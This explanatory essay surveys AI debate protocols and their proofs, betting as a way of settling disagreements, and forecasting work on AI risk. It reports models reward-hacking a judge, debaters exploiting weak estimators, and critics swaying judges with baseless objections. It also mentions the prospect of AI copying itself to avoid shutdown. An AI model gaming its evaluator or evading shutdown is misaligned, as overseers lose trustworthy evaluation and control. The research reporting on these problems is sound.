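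Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can expect a positive reward whatever Bob does, if she can answer every sub-claim and her argument is stable. They also prove that whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with comparable computing power keeps her average reward for lying close to zero. The second proof's procedure for finding this Bob is impractical because it needs the true answers, so training would have to find him.

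Stability means that small chances of error in the sub-claims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If each sub-claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small. If two-thirds of studies support a drug and Alice claims that most do, ρ is 4. If 1,000 steps must all be true, ρ is 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be false. The protocol rejects such an argument even when it is honest.

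The 2025 version had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. The corrected definition uses the chance that each sub-claim, considered by itself, is wrong. Three of the paper's authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and fixed the error.

Beth Barnes didn't think the original version should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this and still accept the honest arguments that look the same. Barnes didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. The stability condition supports this reservation, since it excludes long chains of reasoning whether or not they are sound.

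### Ninety-nine papers

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, in which Bob catches lies by checking at random. Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a subject support her claim, and that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones she lied about, because he has about a one-in-four chance of catching her if he picks one of the 66 at random.

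If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, one bad paper among the 50 would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check them all. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she then loses even if all 50 papers are sound.

When the papers rest on further claims, Bob's chance of catching Alice in a lie shrinks at each level. With three levels and a one-in-four chance at each, his chance of catching her in any one debate is at least 1 in 64. About 190 debates would therefore give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once, though there could be 970,299 claims at the bottom of the tree. Unlike the 2025 guarantee, this one holds for every individual question, not just on average, and Bob's strategy doesn't depend on Alice's.

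Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can consult human judgment only as a black box. If ρ is at least 4 at each of three levels, an error rate of 5% requires at least 58 checks by Bob and the judge together. For the 1,000-step argument, the same error rate requires at least 900. Bets couldn't avoid these checks either, unless one of the arguers already knew where to look.

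*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even when a debate ends in the right verdict, a debater can influence what the judge learns about other matters by choosing among winning arguments.

### Training models to debate

Whether training finds the honest strategies is a separate question, and the early evidence is mixed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou argue that the cause is not just a lack of scale. But their models had about a billion parameters and trained for at most 100 rounds, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

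Simpler forms of debate have done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers trained models on mathematics problems with another model as judge. According to their summary, the judge kept giving higher marks to a model that trained alone, even after its accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. Training with debate reduced this problem. Longer debates helped more when the judge was weaker. Models trained under the weaker judge with a criticism and a rebuttal were nearly as accurate as models trained under the standard judge with only a criticism.

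In separate experiments from July 2026, critics learned to sway a weak judge with harsh but baseless objections, though the answers under debate still became more accurate. The judge's ability may also matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared people and language models as judges, and only the people reliably improved. That is encouraging if Judy is human, but training needs far more verdicts than people have time to give, so models will have to give most of them.

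## The scheme and the custom of betting on beliefs

Economists were arguing about whether people should bet on their opinions before Christiano wrote the essay. They mostly had in mind bets on events, such as who will win an election or how far unemployment will fall. In Christiano's scheme, Alice and Bob bet on what Judy would conclude after studying the matter. This lets them bet on questions that no event will settle, such as whether a higher minimum wage is a cheap way to reduce poverty. Winning such a bet proves that Judy agreed with the winner, but not that the winner was right.

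### The case for betting on events

Robin Hanson, an economist who blogs at Overcoming Bias, considers a bet a form of argument. People usually risk more on claims they believe more strongly, so he thinks an onlooker can reasonably treat willingness to bet as evidence. A commenter on the blog replied that someone who needs an electronic circuit should prefer a design that comes with a competent analysis to one that comes with a bet, because a designer's confidence is weak evidence that the circuit works unless the designer has a good record.

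Bryan Caplan, another economist, credits Hanson with changing his mind about betting and takes a stronger position. His slogan, in Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016), is that people who don't bet are knaves. Caplan, who had won 21 bets in a row, argues in more measured terms on Econlib that betting turns vague language into specific claims, encourages careless people to keep quiet, and in the long run builds track records that even casual observers can use.

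Alex Tabarrok made a similar case in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012). Nate Silver, whose model favoured Barack Obama in the 2012 election, had offered a critic a bet, and the public editor of the New York Times, which published Silver, disapproved. Tabarrok replied that a bet costs a bullshitter more than an honest forecaster, and that Silver should be happy to take either side at the model's odds. He suggested that the newspaper could pick a side at random, stake part of Silver's salary on it, and reveal the side only after the election. Silver would then care about being accurate but not about who won.

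The random choice removes any interest in who wins, but it also seems to remove the reward for accuracy. Suppose Silver says 80% when the true chance is 70%. A ticket that pays $1 if Obama wins is then worth 70 cents on average, so Silver on average loses 10 cents if he buys it for 80 cents and gains 10 cents if he sells it at that price. If a coin toss decides whether he buys or sells, he breaks even on average, as he would if he had said 70%. Exaggerating loses him money only if a well-informed critic picks the side. In Christiano's scheme, Alice always buys the ticket on her own side, so she loses money on average if she exaggerates.

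### Cowen's objections

Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, fears that an obligation to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan replies in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, on Bet On It, that the obligation taxes only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism.

Cowen also holds that people's real bets are their investments, and asks why anyone who can predict the future isn't running a hedge fund. Caplan replies in Bet On It's *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option* that someone could correctly predict that unemployment will fall to 4% and still have no reason to buy shares, because share prices may already reflect the fall. A bet on unemployment would pay as long as the other person disagreed. Caplan has the stronger argument, since owning an index fund reveals very little about a person's opinions on most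 questions.

Cowen likens small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team. He thinks people make them to express something, and that the sums are too small to reveal much. Tabarrok answers in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* that even small bets change what people say, which is one reason prediction markets with small stakes work well.

Cowen's best argument is historical. Science, journalism and corporate innovation have done well for a long time, mostly without personal bets and sometimes while banning them. Hanson replies in *Suspecting Truth-Hiders*, on Overcoming Bias, that existing institutions deserve some deference, but that we should be suspicious of one that discourages accuracy, as we would be of a restaurant that hides things from an inspector. His reply is a good reason to experiment with betting, but a poor reason to call everyone who declines to bet dishonest.

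### Bets on a verdict

The argument about investments doesn't apply to Alice and Bob, because no share price depends on what Judy thinks. Tabarrok once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a question, which is close to Christiano's single bet. He remarked that this bet would be hard to hedge in any market. Tabarrok also mentions that Noah Smith, another economics blogger, made bets with two people who each thought Smith was an idiot to accept. Smith had arranged the bets so that he couldn't lose, so they revealed nothing about his beliefs. Judy does the same when she takes both arguers' bets, but this is an advantage for her, because her income must not depend on her verdict.

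The tax on ideas does apply, but it is mild and falls mostly on stubbornness, because Alice can drop a claim at no cost by accepting Bob's odds. Unlikely ideas are a harder case. A commenter on Hanson's blog pointed out that people with improbable but valuable ideas would be foolish to bet on them at even money. Christiano's scheme lets Alice name her own odds, so she loses nothing by giving her idea the 5% chance she thinks it has. But if Bob also gives it 5%, Judy accepts that number and never hears the idea, even though it might have been the most useful thing either of them could tell her.

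The circuit example is less of a problem, because Hanson wants a bet to persuade the onlooker, while Judy uses bets to choose which analyses to read. She relies on bets alone only when an informed opponent gives similar odds. Alice and Bob are already opponents, and Judy proposes the bets, so it should not matter much that offering a bet can look like declaring conflict, as Hanson suggests in *Why Do Bets Look Bad?* on Overcoming Bias.

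Cowen's historical argument applies fully to Christiano's scheme, which has no track record to compare with the long success of science and journalism. In 2014 Christiano thought the scheme was simple enough to implement and hoped people would eventually see "how it works and why it fails". Nobody seems to have published a trial of it with people or built directly on the essay in later work.

The republished essay drew six comments on LessWrong in 2020. Three were Christiano's own, and one pointed out a slip in the wording. The other two, from cousin_it and lionhearted, raised the objections about collusion, wealth and adverse selection. Christiano wrote in the comments that he still considered the proposal "a very interesting scheme" and was excited about people exploring better mechanisms for resolving arguments.

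### Moderating a forum

Christiano found one practical use for the idea. In 2016 he proposed on LessWrong that software could learn to predict, from readers' votes, which comments a trusted moderator would hide. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had suggested that people bet on the moderator's decisions instead. Christiano thought the two ideas would combine easily because programs can also place bets. The moderator would review a post only when the bettors disagreed persistently enough for the profit to cover the moderator's time. Christiano compared this to his earlier proposal for arbitrating disagreements. In this version, the moderator plays Judy's role and each post is a small dispute.

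Buterin's *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* gives a fuller design. A DAO is an organisation whose members make decisions by voting through software. Every post has its own market. An upvote is an even-money bet that a moderator called Doug would approve the post, and a downvote is a bet that Doug would reject it. If people stake 40 units on approval and 30 on rejection, each upvoter risks only three-quarters of their stake, so the two sides match. Readers' software hides any post with more money against it than for it. Doug may check fewer than one post in 10,000, a day or two after it appears. Bettors on all the other posts get their money back.

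A spammer can upvote their own post, but Buterin argues that this costs money and lets others profit by betting against the post, so the spammers' losses pay for the policing. A commenter asked why anyone would upvote obvious spam, noting that downvoters earn nothing if nobody does. Buterin conceded that some manipulation has to succeed, because if it never did, nobody would have a reason to bet against it.

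The strength of this defence depends on which posts Doug checks. If he picks one in 10,000 at random, a spammer who stakes $10 on a post loses a tenth of a cent on average, which is too little to deter anyone. Buterin also suggests making a check more likely when people have bet more on a post. Christiano's rule goes further. Suppose a review costs $1 and both sides claim a 90% chance of winning. By the formula for Judy's profit, the payout has to be $1.25, so each side risks about $1.13, and the spammer loses all of it whenever someone challenges a post.

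Both designs rely on an honest moderator. Doug could bet on his own decisions, so Buterin would replace him with a large group that votes in the open. A LessWrong commenter worried that people with influence over the moderators would profit from that influence, and Christiano agreed that this was harder to deal with. Buterin would use the markets only for unambiguous spam and scams, a much narrower use than Christiano's, whose examples include judgement calls about wording. On subjective matters, Buterin wants votes to show what the community thinks, rather than what it expects a moderator to think.

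Several people who replied to Buterin had built small versions. One ran on a Reddit forum about Ethereum, where a post came down if the bets stayed against it for an hour. Its developer mainly worried that nobody would bet in favor of most spam, so whoever paid to open a market would earn nothing. No one who replied reported how well the bets predicted the moderators' decisions.

Christiano has also proposed a prediction market in which people would bet internet points. Each person would start with 1,000 points that they could not give away, and anyone could look up anyone else's record. He offered up to $10,000 for a really good version. The bets would be about events, so the proposal belongs to Caplan's tradition.

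### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In 2021 Christiano tried to settle a disagreement of his own by betting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, expected AI progress to include sudden leaps. Christiano expected smoother progress, with AI greatly speeding up the world economy before it became powerful enough to take over. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed this in writing over several sessions and spent much of the time looking for something to bet on.

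Yudkowsky attributed the difficulty mainly to each of them thinking his own view fitted the present world. To predict a particular benchmark, both would look at the trend and at what good forecasters said, and reach similar numbers. Yudkowsky's view allowed for surprises but didn't specify which ones. He could name events that would support Christiano's view, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, but Christiano's view didn't predict them by any early date, so Yudkowsky couldn't win by waiting. He also thought it was too soon to bet and wanted to work out first where their views differed.

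Christiano had offered to bet on almost anything, partly out of frustration at hearing that reality surprises people who think as he does. He argued that if that way of thinking fails in practice, it should get some prediction wrong. But he also foresaw trouble in judging the results, because a leap might come in an application that nobody had been measuring. Christiano would say that it wasn't valuable, while Yudkowsky would see it as a small version of the leap he feared.

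Christiano and Yudkowsky nearly bet on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before the world economy was growing at a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky thought such a proof was somewhat more likely, but doubted that the growth figure was a good test.

The discussion changed one opinion without a bet. The transformer, the design behind most language models, had matched earlier English–German translation systems with roughly a hundredth of the computing power. Christiano found the size of this gain surprising and counted it as evidence against his view.

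Christiano and Yudkowsky did bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the terms. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would be capable of winning a gold medal within the contest's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picked the sixth.

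They staked credibility rather than money. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so if one won, an observer who had trusted them equally would give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If none did, Christiano's relative weight would rise by a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1. After a commenter objected that this was far too much to conclude from one question, Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update less, since neither man had thought about the question carefully.

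In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI's model worked under the students' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Christiano conceded, though his prediction about the hardest problem did better. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder.

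Even this bet needed a judge. On the betting site Manifold, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would pay out if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so traders were betting partly on how the two men would interpret the bet's wording. Early in 2025, traders argued over whether a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems, and one doubted that the two would read the deadline in the same way. Christiano said he would go by the 2025 contest alone.

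Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. Neither he nor Yudkowsky seems to have announced a change in his wider views when the result came. Christiano had also warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that it had little bearing on whether progress is continuous. By the time the bet was settled, one commenter had lost track of what the original disagreement was.

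### Sub-questions about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute made a more systematic attempt to break a disagreement into parts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of work in 2023 by 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were experts in the subject, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The participants read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

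The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The arguments may explain little of the worried group's small fall, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

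One of the best questions was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. They point out that no single question is likely to do much more, because people who expected one answer to bring them together would already disagree less. A person's estimate today is the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. In the researchers' illustration, a worried person at 25% would drop to 6.2% after one answer, which has a 20% chance, and rise to 29.7% after the other, for a weighted average of 25%.

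These sub-questions differ from Christiano's sub-claims, which Judy can settle without waiting until 2030. But the study suggests that some disagreements don't result from a few disputed steps. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. The sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, the kind Judy would have to assemble from sub-claims.

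Scientists who run joint experiments with their critics report somewhat more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of such scholars, about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely abandoned their original theory, though many gained a more detailed idea of when it holds.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that one highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The researchers think this is mostly because a change of mind among trusted people would be a sign of surprising new information. A bet on that question would be much like the one Alice and Bob make about Judy.
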